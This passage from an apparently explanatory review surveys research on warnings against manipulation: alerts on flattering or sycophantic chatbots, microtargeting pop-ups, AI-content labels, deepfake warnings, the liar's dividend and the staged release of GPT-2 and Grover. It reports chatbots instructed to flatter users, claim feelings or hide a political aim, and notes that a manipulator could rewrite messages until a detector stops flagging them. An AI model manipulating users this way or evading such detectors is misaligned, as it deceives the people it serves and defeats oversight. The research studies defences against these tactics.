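| Alert that users had to answer in writing | 63.0%, not significantly lower |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | No significant reduction |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | No significant reduction |

Only the dismissible alert clearly helped, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that making people write a reply would work best. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the written reply did harm or that the briefings were useless. But the weak results for briefings, including the one that resembles playing Bad News, fit the earlier evidence that people seldom use such lessons unprompted.

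People rarely recognised the tactics, even when they resisted them. They could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissible alert was the only one that worked. It changed what people chose without raising the rate of flagging or their reported awareness, so a study that measured only awareness would have missed its effect. Sycophancy labels showed the reverse pattern, changing people's opinions of the chatbot more clearly than their behaviour.

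Flattery was especially hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the suggestion that came with it 77% of the time. They flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories 14% of the time, but still followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. Noticing a tactic seems to have made little difference by itself. These figures may overstate the power of flattery, because some people would have accepted the suggestion without the compliment.

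The alerts could be based on the text partly because the tactics were easy to identify. Two human coders who checked a sample of the conversations agreed well on whether a message was manipulative, with a kappa of 0.78. Smith and colleagues had made their chatbot subtler because people in an early trial recognised its manipulation without help. Automatic labels may therefore be most reliable for obvious manipulation, which users are least likely to need help recognising.

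These papers reveal more to manipulators than a warning label does. Ibrahim and colleagues published the full instructions that made their chatbot take the user's side, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues published an instruction for each tactic. These count as detailed methods, but they are a few sentences of plain English that anyone who wanted a flattering chatbot could write. The detector, AI Watchdog, is potentially more useful to an attacker because it relies on a model that anyone can download. A manipulator could rewrite messages until the detector stopped flagging them. A secret detector would be harder to test messages against, but it would probably have to run on a company's servers, and users would have to send it their private conversations.

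## Telling people that an advert is tailored to them

Labels on a manipulative chatbot point to something in its replies, such as a compliment or a claim to have feelings. A tailored advert may contain nothing like that. Microtargeting, or tailoring, means fitting a message to the traits of the person who receives it, so its extra persuasive effect comes from the match between the message and the reader. Someone who sees only her own version can't tell that other people are seeing different ones.

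Suppose a landlord wants to let the umbrella shop in the desert. He advertises it to sociable people with the slogan "Meet everyone in town", and to quiet people with "A peaceful shop of your own". Telling both groups that he picked the slogan to suit their personality might help them resist the advert. A lesson on fearmongering or false dichotomies wouldn't, because both slogans describe the shop truthfully.

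### Matching adverts to personalities

To tailor an advert to personality, an advertiser has to find out what each person is like and then write a version for each type. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether software could do both. They focused on openness to experience, a trait that separates people who seek novelty from people who prefer the familiar.

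Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues had already built a model, described in *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, that scores how well a text should appeal to people high or low in openness. They gave personality tests to 1,100 Reddit users and trained a first model to predict the results from what those users had written. They applied it to another 10,050 users, then trained a second model to link the predicted personalities to the short stories these people had read. The second model's predictions were weak, with correlations of 0.08 to 0.19.

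Language models have made tailored adverts easy to write. Simchon and colleagues gave GPT-3 and ChatGPT a definition of openness and asked them to rephrase real political adverts for people high or low in that trait. One original called for vaccines to be available to everyone. The version for open people invited them to "Experience the extraordinary", while the version for less open people recommended "the traditional approach". *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that adverts written by language models for particular personalities did about as well as those written by human experts (51.1% against 48.9%).

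Across four studies, about 2,850 British participants each rated the persuasiveness of ten adverts on a five-point scale. For each standard deviation of difference between the reader's openness and the advert's, ratings of real Facebook adverts fell by 0.07 points in one study and 0.08 in another. Ratings fell by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's adverts and 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result was not quite statistically significant.

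These effects are tiny, but the researchers argue that they could matter in a close election. They simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. However, they counted a reader as persuaded if her rating crossed the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 2.99 to 3.01 would count even though it isn't a change in her vote.

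Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reanalysed the same data and found that ratings differed far more between adverts, and between readers, than between matched and mismatched versions. A campaign would therefore gain more from finding its best advert than from tailoring a mediocre one. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, report that tailoring AI-written political messages to readers' demographics did not make them more persuasive, though they expect later models might do better. Personalisation seems to add little in chatbot conversations too.

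Simchon and colleagues considered whether their paper might help manipulators, and decided that regulators and the public needed the evidence more. Their published prompts, like those for the flattering chatbots, are easy for anyone to write. An attacker could gain more from the scoring model, by using it to pick the best match from fifty drafts. The warning that the team tested next uses the same model.

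### Recognising an advert aimed at you

*Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can spot tailored adverts without being warned. British women aged 18 to 40 saw ten adverts for beauty products, five aimed at extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five aimed at introverts. The women had to say whether each advert was aimed at their own personality, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

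The table shows how the 828 participants across two experiments did, grouped by what they had done first. The unrelated material was about how readily people take to new technology.

| Before judging the adverts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| *First experiment* | |
| Unrelated questionnaire, with feedback | 64% |
| Extraversion questionnaire, with feedback | 90% |
| *Second experiment* | |
| Read an unrelated description | 70% |
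| Unrelated description and questionnaire | 67% |
| Read a description of extraversion | 72% |
| Description and extraversion questionnaire, no feedback | 83% |

The feedback showed each woman whether she was an extravert or an introvert and where she would rank among 100 random people. It raised accuracy by 26 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 35). Answering the questionnaire without feedback raised accuracy by 10 points over reading the description alone (2 to 20). The description by itself made no clear difference.

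That last result is a problem for public disclosure. The women lacked knowledge about themselves, which a general explanation of the technique did not provide. A newspaper can report that advertisers target extraverts, but it can't tell each reader whether she is one.

The gain reflected more than suspicion, because someone who called every advert targeted would have been right only half the time, and an analysis that separated skill from response bias gave the same result. But every advert in the test was aimed at one personality type or the other, whereas many adverts in a real feed are not tailored to personality. Someone who has just learned that she is an extravert might wrongly assume that any advert showing a party is targeted at her.

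Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also did not measure whether the women liked the products less, and they leave open whether detecting a targeted advert helps people resist it. An extravert who recognises that a lipstick advert is meant for extraverts may decide that the lipstick is right for her.

*Too see, or not to see?*, a dissertation by Jansen, gives some evidence that awareness and resistance go together. In one of its four studies, people who realised that a political advert was targeted mentally argued against it more, and those who argued against it more thought less of the politician. But the label being tested did no better than an ordinary sponsorship notice at making people realise the advert was targeted, so sceptical people may just have been more likely to notice the targeting. In another of the studies, most participants could not remember seeing the label.

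### A warning that covers the advert

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, used a warning that was hard to overlook because it stayed on top of the advert until the reader closed it. From the second study onwards, it began, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." It then gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

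The researchers ran three studies with people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each participant rated 15 real political adverts, shown without pictures or the advertiser's name. Ten matched the participant's openness and five did not. The pop-up appeared on five of the matching adverts, chosen at random for each person, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings with and without it.

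In Study 1, the pop-up also explained microtargeting and its dangers. In Studies 2a and 2b, this explanation was in the instructions instead, and participants were told that a browser extension had compared each advert's text with their answers to a personality test. The participants in Study 2b had never taken part in the team's earlier microtargeting experiments.

| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
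|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Rating of non-targeted adverts (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Rating of targeted adverts with a warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Rating of targeted adverts without a warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Share of the targeting advantage that the warning removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

The last row uses the regression estimates, so it differs slightly from what the rounded ratings would give.

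Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning had no meaningful impact. Its effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b (p = 0.046), and they discounted that result because all three studies passed an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to treat as zero. They set the threshold at 0.126 points, a tenth of a standard deviation of the ratings.

The advantage of targeting was only 0.215 points in Study 1, 0.149 in Study 2a and 0.171 in Study 2b, so a fall of 0.126 points would remove 59%, 85% and 74% of it respectively. A warning could therefore cancel most of the effect of targeting and still count as having no effect. If 0.126 points is too little to matter, the 0.149 points that targeting gained in Study 2a barely matter either, and there was little for a warning to fix.

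The same problem affects the claim that the studies were large enough. They had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% fall in persuasiveness, but 5% of the average rating is about 0.14 points, or between 63% and 92% of the targeting advantage. The studies could easily have missed the effect of a warning that removed a quarter of that advantage.

Weighting the three estimates by their precision gives a fall of 0.043 points (95% interval 0.003 to 0.082), about a quarter (24%) of the 0.176-point targeting advantage. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 47%, and the range would be wider if it allowed for uncertainty about the advantage. The rise from 12% to 37% across the studies could easily be chance.

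The evidence supports the paper's title better than its conclusion. The warning did fail to eliminate the advantage, since even the upper ends of the 95% intervals for its effect correspond to only 45%, 71% and 74% of the estimated advantage. It seems fairer to call the pop-up weak than useless.

The studies also leave out two comparisons. Everyone learned about microtargeting, either from the instructions or from the first pop-up warning, so the studies did not test how uninformed people react, even to adverts without warnings. The results show what a warning adds to a general explanation, and that targeted adverts kept an advantage after people had read such an explanation. No mismatched advert carried a warning, so it is unclear whether warnings counteract tailoring or would make any advert look slightly worse.

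That second gap matters because the pop-up would often be wrong in practice. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that a close match does not prove that anyone targeted the reader. Carrella and colleagues removed government health adverts after Study 1 because the pop-up might have marked sound scientific advice as manipulation, but people using a browser extension would see such adverts every day.

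People would also have to install the extension. If one person in ten did, and it removed 24% of the tailoring advantage for them, rp in the break-even rule would be 0.024. The extension would then do net harm if advertisers used its scoring model to make tailoring just 2.5% more effective.

### Why the warning did so little

One explanation from Carrella and colleagues is that readers took the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. Jansen's dissertation offers some support. In a study of Instagram labels, a more prominent notice helped people recognise that an advert was targeted at them, and this recognition led them to see more benefits in targeting but not to worry more about privacy. The explanation also fits the persuasion knowledge model, since a person who recognises a tactic may approve of it. For example, an extravert who learns that the umbrella shop's advert was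 meant for sociable people may like the shop more.

Another possibility is that participants did not mind how the researchers got their data. The instructions said that the personality scores came from surveys participants had answered willingly. Carrella and colleagues cite research showing that people object more when a company tracks them across websites or infers their traits. A pop-up revealing that someone had worked out the reader's personality from her browsing might therefore work better than one that mentioned only the advert's style.

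The pop-up may also have told people too little that was new. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that telling people a chatbot's political aim, its method and its instruction to hide that aim cut attitude change from 12.6 points to 6.3 on a 100-point scale. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested also roughly halved attitude change, by their estimate. Anyone can see that a political advert is trying to persuade, so a notice on one reveals less than a notice about a chatbot's hidden aim. But revealing the aim is not always enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a warning that a shopping chatbot would promote some products, together with "Sponsored" labels, lowered the chatbot's success rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant.

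EU law already requires more disclosure than the pop-up gave. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe a regulation under which political adverts that use personal data must include a notice giving recipients the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. For the umbrella shop, that would mean telling recipients that the landlord had chosen people who seemed sociable, and why. Such a notice would be closer to the personal feedback that helped people detect targeting in the 2021 experiments. Carrella and colleagues suggest testing their pop-up with such feedback.

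The warning may also have worked in a way the studies could not detect. They measured persuasiveness by asking people, for example, whether they liked the advert and would click on its link. Someone can agree that an advert is well aimed and still decide to ignore it. Carrella and colleagues defend the measure by citing a study in which anti-vaping adverts that people found persuasive later made them less susceptible to vaping.

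Ratings were a less reliable guide in a study of live adverts. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, by El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, tested AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms, some of them tailored by age or gender. Tailoring did not consistently increase likes, comments and other engagement. Older adults in a survey expected people like them to prefer the advert with language adapted to their age, but in the live test this version reduced engagement among older adults. The test was not properly randomised, because Meta's algorithm chose who saw each advert, and none of the adverts were tailored to personality.

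### Tailored messages from AI systems

The pop-up studies used adverts already published on Facebook. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested disclosure on adverts that GPT-3 had written for different personalities. The researchers told some of their 471 participants that an AI had written the iPhone adverts, and told others that an AI had both written them and tailored them to personality. Neither notice detectably changed people's preference for adverts that matched their personality.

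But participants were choosing between two opposite versions, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. A reader who became equally suspicious of both would have given the same answer as before. The experiment therefore shows that people still preferred the matching advert, but it provides little evidence about whether either advert still made them want an iPhone.

Two later studies measured whether people changed their minds. In one, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three drug company shares, discussed them with an AI adviser that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. When the adviser tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% when it did not. Investors noticed the tailoring, rating it 5.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.39 without tailoring.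 They also felt more influenced, but still moved further towards the adviser's ranking. Matching the adviser's manner of speaking to their personality had no reliable effect on their rankings.

Noticing the tailoring clearly did not cancel its effect on these investors. However, nobody had warned them about it, and resisting it would not always be wise, because arguments about a person's own income and goals may deserve more weight than a slogan in her preferred style.

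Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, did tell people about the tailoring, but only 24 of them. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they learned about the tailoring, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Afterwards, the gap shrank to 0.33 points and ratings fell overall, but their opinions still shifted towards the chatbot's about as much as before.

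The researchers always told people about the tailoring halfway through, so the lower ratings may just reflect boredom with a third and fourth argument. But if the pattern is real, ratings can also make a warning look more effective than it is, because people may rate a message as less persuasive even though it still persuades them.

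## Warnings about AI-generated articles and deepfake videos

A label on AI-made content identifies only what produced the message, whereas a pop-up about microtargeting explains why a reader is seeing it. Lawmakers have still relied heavily on labels. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI-generated content to label it, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that more than two dozen US states have laws on political deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Most of these laws require disclosure but don't restrict the videos.

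### Labels on political arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the text, some saw a label saying a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people's support for the policy by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, to how accurate people thought the message was, or to whether they would share it, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

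Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The data are from 2024, and trust in AI may have changed since.

The result doesn't necessarily mean that labelling failed. The researchers had corrected errors in the texts, and a good argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Their label also described the AI as an expert trained in US policy, which is more flattering than a plain "AI-generated" tag. The experiment shows that people don't automatically discount an argument because an AI wrote it. Similarly, a banner saying that a chatbot was not human had no effect on its users. Whether a label would help people reject a false argument can't be determined from this experiment.

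A label could also discredit the wrong content. The Debrief describes research in which disclosing AI use made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible.

### Distrusting the source and correcting the error

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. In two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans, most participants read such an article, and a control group read something harmless. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with statements about economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

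Before reading the article, some participants read a passage explaining why AI can be unreliable. The first, 174-word version explained that AI systems reproduce human biases and can't tell accurate information from inaccurate information. The second was longer and added that AI can invent statistics, quotations and experts. Spearing and colleagues call these passages inoculations, though they criticise the source rather than refute a weakened version of the article's arguments.

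Both passages lowered general trust in AI-generated information by about 0.4 standard deviations. The table gives estimates of how much of the article's influence each treatment removed, based on the reported test statistics and assuming groups of about equal size.

| Treatment | Influence removed | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it "can make mistakes", after the article | 10% | No |
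| Short warning about AI, before the article | 11% | No |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| Longer warning about AI, before the article | 30% | No (p = 0.071) |
| Correction, after the article | 43% | Yes |
| Longer warning and correction | 76% | Yes |

Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference between corrections and warnings about the source when they compared the two directly (p = 0.41), so their results don't show that corrections work and source warnings don't. Averaged across the two experiments, the source warning had a benefit of about 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.36), so a small effect is quite possible. Spearing and colleagues also go too far in saying that the combined treatment eliminated the article's influence. About a quarter of it remained, although the experiment was too small to distinguish that remainder from zero.

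There is still good reason to expect corrections to work better than warnings. Suppose the prospective owner of the umbrella shop reads an AI-written article on the desert town's climate. A warning that AI invents statistics gives her reason to doubt every figure, but she can't tell which ones are wrong. She could ignore them all and lose the accurate ones, or trust the plausible ones and perhaps accept the invented rainfall total. She would learn from a correction that the rainfall total is false. Spearing and colleagues similarly suggest that their readers became more sceptical of AI but didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

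This may also be why the longer warning seemed to work better than the short one. The second article cited an invented professor and conference, and the longer warning described that kind of fabrication. But the difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

The 77-word correction said that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, then listed criticisms of trickle-down economics, such as that it mostly benefits the wealthy. The researchers measured the article's influence by asking whether people agreed with trickle-down economics, so some of the correction's effect may have come from arguing against trickle-down economics rather than from correcting errors.

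Corrections are also slow, because someone has to read and check each article first, while a warning about AI can cover every article in advance. A source warning might work better if it were more specific. In *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024) attacked a source's credibility after people had seen the misinformation. According to Spearing and colleagues' summary, people relied less on the misinformation when they learned of the source's conflict of interest or poor record. Those facts concern one source, whereas "AI makes mistakes" also applies to millions of accurate texts.

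Spearing and colleagues didn't test accurate AI-written text, so the fall in general trust may have been a drawback. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* summarises the evidence more favourably but has the same gap. It describes a review of 24 trials in which brief explanations of how AI generates content, and of the errors it makes, reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Without the matching figure for true content, we can't tell how much of this reduction came from better discernment. The review also found that the effects of labels varied widely with their wording and design.

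### Training people to spot deepfakes

Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared two ways of preparing people for political deepfakes. According to AM 920 The Answer's *‘Inoculation’ helps people spot political deepfakes, study finds*, a third of the participants read a text warning about the threat and characteristics of deepfakes, a third played an interactive game in which they tried to identify deepfakes, and the rest had no preparation. Everyone then watched a deepfake of either Joe Biden or Donald Trump.

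Inoculation made people find the deepfake less credible, and it made them more aware of deepfakes, more willing to debunk them and more likely to look for further information. But nobody in the experiment watched a real video, so the results don't show whether people became better at telling real videos from fake ones or just more suspicious of videos in general. Deepfakes that went against viewers' own attitudes led to greater agreement with the disinformation in them, contrary to the idea that people believe what suits them.

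Two other studies offer better evidence that training can work. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people watched either an inoculation video that analysed examples of deepfakes or a control video, then classified ten videos as real or fake. The inoculated group was more accurate by 0.63 standard deviations. If half of the videos were real, participants can't have improved just by suspecting every video. Huang and Hu (2025) found in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* that tips on identifying deepfakes improved detection.

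Participants in both studies were told to look for fakes, a prompt people don't get in a social media feed. Advice about visible flaws will also go out of date as forgers fix them.

### Doubt about real videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, did include real videos. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake of the same speech. Each of 1,396 Americans saw one version, with or without a warning above it. The warning said that computer scientists were concerned about deepfakes, in which a computer can make people appear to say things they never said.

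The warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when the video was fake and by 0.73 points when it was real. People therefore became slightly worse at telling real and fake videos apart, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.19). Given this p-value, the warning is unlikely to have improved this ability by more than about 0.1 points.

In a second experiment, 1,925 people who knew that Mitt Romney was a Republican watched real footage from 2002 in which he promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had supported access to abortion at some point by 14.1 percentage points.

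In the first experiment, the warning raised the share of viewers who called the fake speech a deepfake from 24.2% to 35.4%. If these rates held in a feed of 960 real videos and 40 deepfakes, the warning would lead a viewer to identify four or five more deepfakes and to reject about 100 more real videos.

Placing the warning directly above the clip probably made this worse, because a sensible viewer might take it as a hint about that clip. Ternovski and colleagues note that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they watch a particular video, and don't claim that every kind of information about deepfakes would have the same effect.

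*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) found similar confusion when people watched five videos and knew that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged just the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. However, among the remaining half or so, about two in five chose correctly, which is twice the rate expected from guessing.

### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

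A warning can instead be about a particular video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, viewers watched John Carter, an invented local official, apparently admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat.

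The second experiment compared a generic warning that deepfakes exist with a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. It used a deepfake and a real recording of the same script. The table shows how guilty viewers thought Carter was, on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). A control group, who couldn't hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine, gave an average rating of −0.29.

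| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed a little under two-thirds of the deepfake's influence. Some, but not all, of the remaining influence came from people who hadn't believed the warning. Across the three experiments, 129 people saw a warning and a deepfake and then said the video was fake. Half of them still judged the person guilty because of what was in the video.

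Someone who knows that a confession is fabricated has no reason to treat it as evidence. But John Carter doesn't exist, so asking whether he is guilty is a bit like asking about a film character, whom viewers can consider guilty even though they know the crime was staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this may have confused participants, although they found no sign of it in the participants' written explanations.

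Other evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond the fictional setting. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who recognised the videos as fake. Discrediting the person on screen may not help either. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), the video showed a supposed witness accusing someone of a crime. Attacking the witness's credibility did not make a label saying the video was fake any more effective.

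Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they may make people distrust all videos, but their own results are mixed. The generic warning reduced the deepfake's influence by 1.41 points and the real video's by 0.69. The larger drop for the deepfake would count as better discernment, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments by Ternovski and colleagues support the advice more strongly.

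None of these studies would help forgers much. Clark and Lewandowsky name the face-swapping program they used, but it already existed. Spearing and colleagues describe how they tested 20 misleading statements on 59 people and kept the seven most persuasive, a method that any advertiser would know. However, a dishonest politician could use one result in the table. Falsely labelling the real confession as a deepfake removed about a third of its effect.

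### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people gain by dismissing real evidence against them as fake. For example, the American mayor Jim Fouts called recordings of himself making derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", even though experts had confirmed they were real. The more the public knows about deepfakes, the more believable such denials might become.

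*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, all now out of office, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake, while the others saw no reply. In one version of the reply, the politician said it is hard to know what is true nowadays, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

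Among people who had read about the scandal, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even supporters of the other party viewed the politician more favourably.

When people had watched the scandal on video, calling it a deepfake failed to raise support in three of four tests. The exception, a version that blamed opponents, raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022, just after the midterm elections. Party loyalties may have been stronger then. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment in February 2021 to 8%. The experiments took place before tools for making convincing fakes became widely available, so video may not stay this persuasive.

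Two other expected effects did not appear. A politician's claim of fakery did not lower trust in the media compared with saying nothing. It also did not raise support for the politician significantly more than a plain denial (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.167), although it did raise support by 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology.

The comparison with a plain denial matters most for deciding whether to warn the public. If "that story is fake news" works no better than "I never said that", warning people about fakes gives liars little extra help. But Schiff and colleagues point out that awareness of misinformation may make plain denials more believable too. Their experiments varied what the politician said, not what the audience knew, so they can't show whether awareness makes both kinds of denial more believable or neither. A better test would show some people a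 warning like the one Ternovski and colleagues used, then have a politician deny a real video, and see whether the denial worked better on those who had seen the warning.

Another experiment showed that fact-checking can eliminate this benefit to liars, according to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of this research. A fact-check gives people a verdict on the particular story, so they don't have to guess from a general warning whether to believe it.

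## The release of GPT-2 and Grover in 2019

In 2019, two research teams each had to decide whether to publish a language model they had built that could write a passable fake news article. Publishing the model would give people a tool, whereas warnings about deepfakes only describe a technique.

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced its model GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misuses that worried the researchers, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI published sample texts, a technical paper and the smallest and weakest of four versions. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset.

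### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI then released the larger versions one at a time. The table follows its announcements.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | On familiar topics, the full model wrote a reasonable sample about half the time. |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model this capable. |
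| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2. |
| November | 1.5 billion | There was "no strong evidence of misuse so far". |

During the delay, OpenAI arranged for four research organisations to study the larger versions. At Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found hand-picked GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version. This reasoning is weak because small increases, each measured only against the previous version, can add up to a large one.

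*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of misuse. The researchers monitored forums where people organise disinformation and online abuse. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the researchers found no sign that they were writing the necessary code. The researchers attributed these discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to media attention after the February announcement. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, also found that discussion of misuse correlated with media coverage. OpenAI may therefore have attracted some of the people it was worried about by announcing that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, though apparently they did not go on to misuse it.

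Skilled groups don't plan operations on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. But the professional threat analysts OpenAI consulted for the GPT-3 paper, about six months after the full GPT-2 became public, had seen no discernible change in such groups' operations either. Delaying GPT-2's full release probably prevented little misuse, because the model was too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist.

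### A fake-news generator as a defence

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover to study machine-written fake news before it became common. Grover, described in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), can take a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" and write the article in the style of a chosen website, with invented authors. Online workers rated real propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. They were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style. The team didn't test whether readers believed the claims.

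The team also turned Grover into a detector, which distinguished Grover's articles from human ones with 92% accuracy. The best detectors built from other models reached 73%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders need access to strong generators. However, they had trained the detector on 5,000 articles from the same model whose articles it had to detect. When they used no more than 256 of those articles and added others from a smaller Grover, accuracy was about 78%.

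OpenAI's results weaken the argument further. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed to generate text, and identified GPT-2's writing about 95% of the time. It outperformed detectors built from GPT-2 models of similar size. Training such a detector requires samples of machine-written text but not the generator, and OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May, six months before it released the largest. Still, attackers can retrain a model to change its style. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from at least 83% to 76%. Defenders who have the model can prepare by retraining it themselves.

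Even a detector with 95% accuracy isn't good enough for a platform. Given 960 human-written articles and 40 machine-written ones, a detector that was 95% accurate on both kinds would catch 38 of the machine-written articles and wrongly flag 48 of the human-written ones. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

The two teams' release policies were more alike than their arguments. The Grover team published its code and smaller versions of the model in June, but at first shared the largest version only with the more than 30 research teams that applied. It released that version to everyone several months later.

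### The case for each side

Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover work, argued for its release in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He estimated that training the largest Grover cost $35,000, which a serious propagandist could easily afford, so he thought keeping it secret would mainly handicap defenders. He also thought the immediate danger was small because existing models needed so much human direction. Later defensive research built on Grover. For instance, *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) extended detection to articles with pictures, using mismatches between images and text as a clue.

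Two master's students at Brown University replicated the largest GPT-2 before OpenAI released it, to try to show that secrecy was futile. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that they did this with no previous experience in language modelling and about $50,000 worth of computing. But Google provided the computing, and the students adapted Grover's published code. Their success therefore also supports restraint, because it shows how much easier published code makes replication.

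Supporters of restraint could see value in a delay without believing that secrecy would last. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also considers people who are skilled enough to use a released model but not to create one. Solaiman and colleagues gave the example of the DeepFakes app, which had made face-swapping available to unskilled users.

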